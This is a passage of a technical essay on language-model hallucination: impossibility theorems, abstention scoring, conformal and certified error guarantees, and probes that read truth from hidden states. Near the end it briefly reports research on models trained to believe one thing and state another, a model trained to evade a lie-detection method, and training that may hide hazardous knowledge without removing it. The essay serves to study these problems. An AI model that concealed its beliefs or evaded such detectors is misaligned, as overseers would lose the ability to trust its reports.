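This limit still applies to a calibrated model that can say "I don't know". Such a model gives that answer about as often as it appears in the training text. The rest of the time it has to name a date, even for people it has never read about. A model that declined whenever it had not seen the answer would make no errors, but its δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know".

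The first stage of training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better by rescaling its probabilities. Later stages have other objectives, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Developers could use these later stages to teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with even a small chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

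Under one proposal, each question states a confidence target t. A correct answer earns one point, declining earns none, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 90%, an error loses nine points, so a model that is 95% sure gains half a point on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure loses one point on average. This rewards a model for declining when its confidence is below the target, but it doesn't guarantee any particular error rate, because a model may misjudge how sure it should be.

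None of this depends on sensitivity to wording. The birthday theorem even assumes that each fact can be written in only one way. In another of their examples, the error comes from too little sensitivity. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two, so it makes the same predictions after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". If the only permitted endings are "her mind" and "his mind", it must be wrong at least half the time. An option to decline would avoid these errors.

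### A wrong answer for every computable model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) starts from a broader premise, treating a language model as any computer program that returns an output for every input, and truth as a function f that gives the single correct output for each. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

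Their proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models at all their stages of training as the rows of a table, and all possible prompts as the columns. They define the correct answer to the first prompt as something other than the first model's output, the correct answer to the second prompt as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model in the table is then wrong at least once. In a variation of the proof, every model is wrong on infinitely many prompts.

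Xu and colleagues choose f after the models are fixed, so their proof shows only that each model would be wrong under some possible set of correct answers. If a model answers "Canberra", they can define another city as correct. They conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, since their formal world is part of it. This doesn't follow for a fixed set of real questions, because a program with a table of the world's capitals can get every capital right.

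Being wrong on infinitely many prompts may also matter little in practice. A model that failed only on prompts of more than a billion words would be wrong on infinitely many prompts, but no user would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this distinction in its title.

The argument is stronger for problems that are hard to compute. For example, no program can decide in every case whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another. A model that always answers yes or no must therefore get some cases wrong, but a model that may decline could leave the cases it can't settle unanswered.

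Under the formal definition, declining would count as an error whenever f gives a different answer. Xu and colleagues relax this in their discussion by letting a model decline any number of questions, so a model that never answers never hallucinates. But if the model answers a question outside its training data, some f makes that answer wrong, so abstention avoids the theorem completely only if the model declines every unseen question. Access to an outside database also avoids the theorem, which covers only models that learn from examples of inputs and correct outputs.

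The proof again takes no account of wording. It treats each prompt as a separate input, whether or not another prompt means the same thing.

### Conformal prediction

These theorems don't prevent a developer from keeping false answers below 10% by having the model decline when it seems unsure. The developer needs a rule for how sure the model must be to answer, and conformal prediction provides such a rule, with a guarantee.

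Suppose a system answers only when the model's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, is above a threshold. The developer takes 99 questions with known answers that played no part in building the system, and scores each one by the lowest threshold that would prevent a false answer. If the model is right, the score is 0. If it wrongly answers "Sydney" with a confidence of 70, the score is 70, because the system would decline at that threshold.

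For a 10% error target, the developer sets the threshold at the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If the model got 75 questions right and 24 wrong, the 75 smallest scores are 0, and the threshold is the confidence of the 15th least confident wrong answer. At most nine of the 24 wrong answers have confidence above it.

The guarantee for a new question comes from a counting argument. The new question also has a score, still unknown, which makes 100 in total. If the new question is exchangeable with the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is among the 90 smallest with 90% probability, and in that case the threshold is high enough to prevent a false answer. In general, with n examples and an error target α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 10% target therefore needs at least nine examples, and a 1% target at least 99.

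Cases are exchangeable if every order of arrival is equally likely, so that nothing distinguishes the new question from the old ones. This is true of independent draws from one distribution, but not if the old questions came from a textbook and the new one is a customer's casual question.

The guarantee holds for any model and any measure of confidence. If the model is often as confident when wrong as when right, the threshold will be high and the system will decline many questions it could have answered correctly.

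The 90% is an average over possible sets of examples as well as over new questions. With 99 examples and no tied scores, the true rate for a particular set has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so an unlucky developer might get 86%. The binomial intervals used for statistical certificates instead bound the rate of the particular system under test, at a stated confidence.

### Removing doubtful claims from an answer

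When only one claim in a long answer is false, declining to answer would also discard the true ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, removed the doubtful claims and kept the rest. They used GPT-4 to write each answer, split it into claims, score the claims and merge the remaining ones into a new text.

Their best scoring method samples five more answers to the same prompt and counts how many contain each claim. Suppose an answer about Abraham Lincoln says that he was the 16th president (also in all five other answers), that he was a lawyer (in four) and that he was born in Idaho (in one). Keeping only claims that appear in at least two of the other answers removes the false birthplace and leaves the two true claims.

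For each calibration question, the method finds the lowest threshold at and above which all remaining claims are true. It then uses the ranking rule above to pick one threshold for all questions. With an error target of 10%, there is at least a 90% probability that a new answer will contain no false claims. An empty answer counts as correct, so in the worst case the method can meet the target by removing every claim.

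Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 inputs from each of three datasets and checked the claims by hand. Only 25% to 30% of GPT-4's short biographies were entirely correct before the method removed any claims. Removing about half of the claims raised this to about 80%. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers from 78% to 93%. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% raised it by about 15 percentage points.

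The shortened answers can be much less useful. GPT-4's answer to a question about John Estes listed four people with that name and included a note that more information was needed. After the removal, only the part about the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes was left. The remaining text was more reliable, but a user who meant a different John Estes would no longer learn from it that there were others.

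The small datasets also limit the evidence. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each dataset in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The results averaged close to the targets but varied between splits, with a standard deviation of about nine points. The guarantee also depends on what counts as correct. Mohri and Hashimoto accepted subjective claims and rejected claims they could not verify, and a stricter or looser judge would produce a different threshold.

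The extra answers all come from the same prompt, so the count doesn't test whether rewording the prompt would change the answer. If one wording reliably leads a model to say "Sydney", that false claim will probably get the highest score. The calibration step allows for such errors only as often as they occur among the calibration questions.

### Deferring to a person

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (August 2026), Shen tested a system that passes doubtful questions to a person. The tests covered 11 open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and stated its confidence as a whole number. The questions came from ARC-Challenge and from TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions.

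This guarantee limits the error rate among the questions that the system answers, which is a stricter standard than the conformal one. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, declines to answer 90 and gets five of the other ten wrong. It gives false answers to 5% of the questions it receives, but half of the answers it gives are false.

For each model and dataset, Shen used 200 questions to choose a threshold and computed an upper bound on the error rate above it, at 95% confidence. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best would otherwise overstate that confidence, so the method divides the 5% chance of a wrong bound among the candidate thresholds. If no threshold has an upper bound within the error limit, the system passes every question to a person.

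With an error limit of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and dataset received a certificate:

| Model and dataset | Questions answered | Errors among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a limit of 10%, none of the combinations passed. But Qwen2.5-14B had an error rate of only 8.1% on the ARC test questions, so the likely obstacle was the small number of calibration questions. With 200 questions and 20 candidate thresholds, a system that answers everything can make at most eight errors and still be certified below 10%. A model with an error rate of 8.1% would make about 16, and would need roughly 2,000 questions for an even chance of passing. A missing certificate therefore doesn't show that a model's error rate exceeds the limit.

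The models' stated confidence was also a weak guide to their errors. Its median was between 80 and 100 for every model on both datasets, even for models that were right only about a quarter of the time. Shen converted the stated confidences into more realistic probabilities. For Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, 100 became 94% and 90 became 69.6%. The threshold was 70.2%, so the system declined to answer a legal question that the model had answered incorrectly with a confidence of 90. The conversion makes thresholds easier to interpret, but Shen proved that it can't improve the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors, because it leaves the questions in the same order of confidence.

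Shen then applied thresholds chosen on ARC to TruthfulQA. All five models tested exceeded the 20% limit:

| Model | Certified on ARC | TruthfulQA questions answered | Errors among the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | No | 99.4% | 32.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | No | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | No | 14.4% | 50.6% |

The two largest excesses, of about 30 points, came from models that had no certificate on ARC either. The two certified models had excesses of 1.3 and 10.8 points. TruthfulQA is also deliberately misleading and covers different subjects, so switching to it is a much larger change than a rewording.

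Shen also found a defect in the dataset that shows how a valid guarantee can be worthless. In the study's version of TruthfulQA, the first option was correct for all 817 questions. A program that always picked the first option would have received a certificate, valid for any new question with the same defect. Shen shuffled the options before running the models, which reduced that program's score to 24.8%.

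### One average over many wordings

A conformal guarantee, like a certified rate, is an average, so a system can be much less reliable for some wordings than for others. Suppose a system is reliable, meaning that it gives a correct answer or declines, on 98% of prompts in textbook English and 50% of prompts in casual English. If one-sixth of all prompts are casual, the average is 90%. The system then meets a 90% guarantee, but someone who always writes casually gets a false answer half the time.

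The guarantee no longer applies if casual prompts become more common, because new prompts are then not exchangeable with the calibration examples.

Of the two studies, only Shen's tested a reworded prompt. On TruthfulQA, the rewording changed the accuracy of the three models tested by at most four percentage points. The models were still overconfident, and converting their confidence still helped. Shen doesn't report whether the certified threshold for Qwen2.5-14B, the only one of the three with a certificate on TruthfulQA, kept errors below 20% under the new wording. Individual answers can also change while average accuracy stays stable, as in the earlier paraphrase studies.

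A developer who can recognise casual prompts can set a separate threshold for them. Conformal prediction then gives a 90% guarantee within each group, as long as the group's new prompts are exchangeable with its calibration examples. The number of calibration examples needed grows with the number of groups, and the guarantee covers only the groups the developer thought of. Shen similarly recommends a separate certificate for each model and task.

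### Can the guarantee hold for every prompt?

Ideally, the 90% guarantee would hold for each individual prompt. In 2021, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues examined how close conformal methods can come to this without assumptions about the data. Earlier work had shown that such a guarantee is impossible for numerical predictions when inputs vary continuously, unless the predictions are too vague to be useful. The calibration data will almost never contain the exact input that comes next, so they cannot rule out that this input is an exception.

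Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, which must hold within every possible group that makes up at least a given share of the inputs. A crude way to achieve it is to tighten the limit on errors overall. If errors affect at most 1.67% of all prompts, they can affect at most 10% of any group that makes up one-sixth of the prompts, even if every error falls in that group. Barber and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no method can do much better. A developer who wants a 90% guarantee for every possible group of that size therefore has to aim for about 98.3% overall, and the system will decline far more often.

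Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so the theorem about continuous inputs doesn't apply to them exactly. Some prompts, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", may occur often enough to test individually. Most longer prompts occur only once, so the same difficulty remains for them. A system that declines every unfamiliar prompt would satisfy the guarantee, just as it would fall outside the theorem of Xu and colleagues.

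A deterministic system always gives the same response to the same prompt, and that response is either false or not. A guarantee of 90% reliability on each prompt is therefore a universal guarantee that the system never gives a false answer.

Conformal prediction can, however, cover a fixed list of wordings for each question. Suppose a developer has 99 questions and runs 20 wordings of each, all produced by the same rule. She gives each question the highest score among its wordings. If the model correctly answers "Canberra" to 19 wordings but answers "Sydney" to the other with a confidence of 80, the question's score is 80. With the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as the threshold, there is at least a 90% probability that a new question gets no false answer under any of its 20 wordings. The new question must be exchangeable with the old ones, and the same rule must produce its wordings.

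This follows from the same counting argument, applied to whole questions instead of single prompts. Neither Mohri and Hashimoto nor Shen tested such a version, so it isn't clear how many questions a real model would still answer. One confident error in 20 wordings gives a question a high score, so a model that is sensitive to wording would have to decline often.

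## Looking for knowledge inside the model

Most of the tests and guarantees so far are based on a model's output. With an open model, researchers can also look for knowledge in the third sense by checking whether the hidden states favour the right answer. If the hidden states favoured Canberra under every wording, a wrong answer would mean only that the model sometimes fails to express what it knows.

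The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property, such as whether a statement is true, from a hidden state. Researchers run many true and false statements through the model, record the hidden state at the end of each, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

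### Scoring pairs of answers

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared what models express with what a probe can read from them. They pair correct answers with incorrect ones and define a model's knowledge of a fact, under any given scoring method, as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

External scores use only the model's token probabilities. One is the probability of generating the answer, with or without an adjustment for length. Another, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. The internal score is computed by a linear probe from the hidden state after the model has processed the question and a proposed answer.

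The table shows scores from Google's Gemma-2-9B for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
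| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe shows perfect knowledge under this definition, which depends only on the order of the scores. But both correct answers scored below 50%, so the probe would have rejected them if used as a yes-or-no test.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had a language model judge them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe ranked more pairs correctly than any external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40% (for example, 70% of pairs instead of 50%). It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

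The definition averages over all paraphrases of a question, but the experiment used only one wording per fact to save computation. It therefore doesn't show whether rewording the questions would change the probe's ranking.

### Answers missing from 1,000 samples

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe still ranked it above every incorrect one. The share was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

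Luck could explain some of these cases. The model produced only four different wrong answers about the Volvo B58, so a random ranking would put a single correct answer first one time in five. It is less likely that the probe learned to treat improbable answers as correct, because Gekhman and colleagues used the model's own greedy answers as the correct examples in its training.

This kind of knowledge is of little use to someone asking a question. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to those samples would have raised it to 32.0%, but only someone who already knew the answer could add it.

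### How far the internal state moves

In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a model's internal states stay the same when a question changes. They used 16 models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The test covers 2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematics problems. Variants that change the wording, format, context or language bring the total to 76,766 prompts.

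Their main measure uses the hidden state just before the model starts its answer:

1. Average the states for all variants of one kind, such as all the paraphrases of a question.
2. Remove any shift that affects all questions alike, such as the general effect of switching to French.
3. Measure the remaining distance from the state for the original question.
4. Divide by the typical distance between two different questions of the same type. The result is the drift.
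5. Take the median drift across the kinds of change, average it over the last quarter of the layers, and compute `stability = 1 / (1 + drift)`.

A stability of 0.5 therefore means that changing the question moved the state by the typical distance between two different facts. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.407 on factual questions, which implies an average drift of at least 1.46 times that distance. It still answered 81% of them correctly, so a large drift often leaves the answer unchanged.

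Stability did help predict which correct answers would hold up when the question was changed. Qwen2.5-7B was tested on kinds of change that had not been used to measure stability. Among questions it had answered correctly in their original form, its accuracy was 83.8% for those with high stability and 66.3% for those with low stability. A second measure, of whether the facts within a group keep the same relative distances, showed a similar gap, with 90.1% against 65.8%.

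The output already contained much of this information. Shi and colleagues predicted failures on Qwen2.5-7B from output features alone with a score of 0.715, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding both internal measures raised the score to 0.733.

High stability also does not indicate that a model is correct. Gemma-3-1B solved 2.2% of the mathematics problems with a stability of 0.684, while Qwen2.5-32B solved 75.6% with a stability of 0.565. Larger models did not consistently have more stable states either. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had higher average accuracy than the 14-billion-parameter one (81.1% versus 78.4%) but lower stability (0.480 versus 0.545).

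These results suggest that a fact has no single, fixed internal form that researchers can read regardless of the prompt's wording. The model's internal state depends on the prompt, so researchers who read it under one prompt see only one variant.

### What a probe learns

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out that researchers can train probes only on statements they can label with confidence. On such statements, a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" would do as well as one that detects truth.

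Even an accurate probe might use information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster can make excellent predictions by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those predictions or act on them. To show that the model uses a hidden state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the answer changes.

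Shi and colleagues did this by copying the state from the original question into the model's run on a changed version. Copying in the last quarter of the layers restored the right answer in 87% of cases, compared with 7% when the state came from a different question of the same type, so the states carry information about the particular fact. But as in Liu and Chu's copying experiment, a strong effect in late layers follows partly from the network's design.

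A probe may also pick up information that isn't specific to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared how well probes predict whether a model's answer is correct when they use that model's hidden states and when they use another model's. Using the model's own states gave almost no advantage on a random sample of questions. The advantage was about 5% on factual questions where the models disagreed, and there was none on mathematics. This is some evidence of knowledge specific to a model, but much less than a probe's raw accuracy suggests.

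*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most "hidden" knowledge is already visible in the logits. In a controlled test where models judged whether answers were valid, the gap between a model's logits for "yes" and "no" ranked the answers well, scoring 0.887 to 0.980. Using a probe raised the score by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models often answered wrongly because the cut-off between yes and no was in the wrong place. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, changing the prompt moved the cut-off but hardly affected the ranking.

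This is encouraging for anyone who can see token probabilities, because the ranking barely depends on the prompt, whereas answers changed with the wording in the paraphrase tests. This finding doesn't fully explain the results in *Inside-Out*, where the probe also beat P(True), a similar measure. But the 2026 paper also found that ten surface features of the answers predicted correctness on new data at least as well as probes did. Some of the probe's advantage in *Inside-Out* could therefore come from the form of the answers.

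### Negated statements

A simple test of whether a probe detects truth is to add "not" to the statements it classifies. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model, using simple statements about topics such as animals and cities. The probes classified 81% to 83% of new scientific statements correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to between 53% and 60%.

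They also tested an unsupervised method, which needs no labels and looks for a property on which a statement and its negation always differ. The probes found such a property, but in two of the three layers tested it was whether the sentence contained a negation. Accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%.

The best reply comes from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, who explain why these probes fail. They model the hidden state for a statement as

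`state = topic average + t × G + t × p × P`

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. G and P are two directions in the space of hidden states. Going from false to true moves the state along G + P for ordinary statements, but along G − P for negated ones.

A probe trained only on ordinary statements learns roughly the direction G + P. How well this separates negated statements depends on the dot product of the two directions:

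`(G + P) · (G − P) = ‖G‖² − ‖P‖²`

If G and P are equally long, the result is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If P is longer, the result is negative and the probe tends to label true negated statements as false and false ones as true, which would explain accuracy below 50%.

The remedy is to train on both kinds of statement and use G. On Llama-3-8B, a probe built this way classified about 94% of statements on new topics correctly. It also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or", although its training data contained neither. An ordinary linear probe trained on the same mixture did just as well on new topics, so the balanced training data probably mattered more than the new method. Levinstein and Herrmann had added negations on only one topic. They also used a different model and only its late layers, so the two results are not directly comparable.

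### Altered text, personas and hidden beliefs

Bürger and colleagues showed that a probe can work on negated statements, but they tested only a limited range of statements. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typing errors, unusual word order, negation and translation into French and Spanish. They retrained the probes on each altered version, so a probe could not fail merely because it had never seen such text.

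Across ten models, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less like ordinary training text, even for questions that the model answered correctly in their usual form. Automatic tools changed the text, and a badly garbled or mistranslated sentence may no longer state the fact clearly. Still, the results suggest that the information itself, not only the probe, depends on how the text is written.

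The text around a statement matters too. *GRADE* (2026) reports that adding a document that doesn't help answer the question can greatly change the hidden states used to detect knowledge gaps. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the resulting falsehoods reliably. The paper, which Bürger co-wrote, calls current probes "far from reliable".

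A harder test uses models trained to hold one belief and state another. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 such models and checked their hidden beliefs using their written reasoning. Detectors based on hidden states or token probabilities worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but they performed much worse on the 13 trained models. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

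Reading a model's internal states therefore doesn't avoid the dependence on wording. A probe can give evidence that a model holds a fact it fails to state, but researchers have to measure the probe's accuracy on a specified range of statements, just as they do for the model's answers.

### Showing that a model doesn't know something

One correct answer shows that some prompt elicits a fact, but wrong answers, however many, cannot show that no prompt does. If 1,000 independent samples from one prompt never contain the answer, its probability under that prompt and those settings is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. A different wording could still elicit it.

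This may be a failure of recall. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites work by Calderon and colleagues, who found that the most capable models are limited by recall and not by which facts they have stored. If so, a wrong answer from one of these models is weak evidence that the fact is missing.

A model may contain information that a probe fails to detect. The information may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read. Someone can also deliberately train the model to hide it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to evade the paper's own method of reading withheld knowledge, and recommends combining that method with other checks.

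This matters when a developer claims to have removed hazardous knowledge from a model by further training. A chance-level test score shows that the model does no better than guessing on those questions in that form, but the score would be the same whether the training erased the information or only stopped the model from expressing it. The difference matters most for open models, because users can change the prompts, settings and even parameters after the developer has finished testing.

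Evidence that a model lacks some information is stronger if the model never encountered it. A model that has read nothing about one of Allen-Zhu and Li's fictional people can only guess that person's randomly assigned birth date. Excluding text from training is less conclusive when a model could work out the knowledge from other material, as may be the case for much hazardous knowledge. If the model has already seen the information, a developer can report how rarely it answered questions from a stated distribution and how the test tried to elicit the answers. That supports a claim about the model's behaviour under those conditions, which is weaker than a claim that the knowledge is gone.
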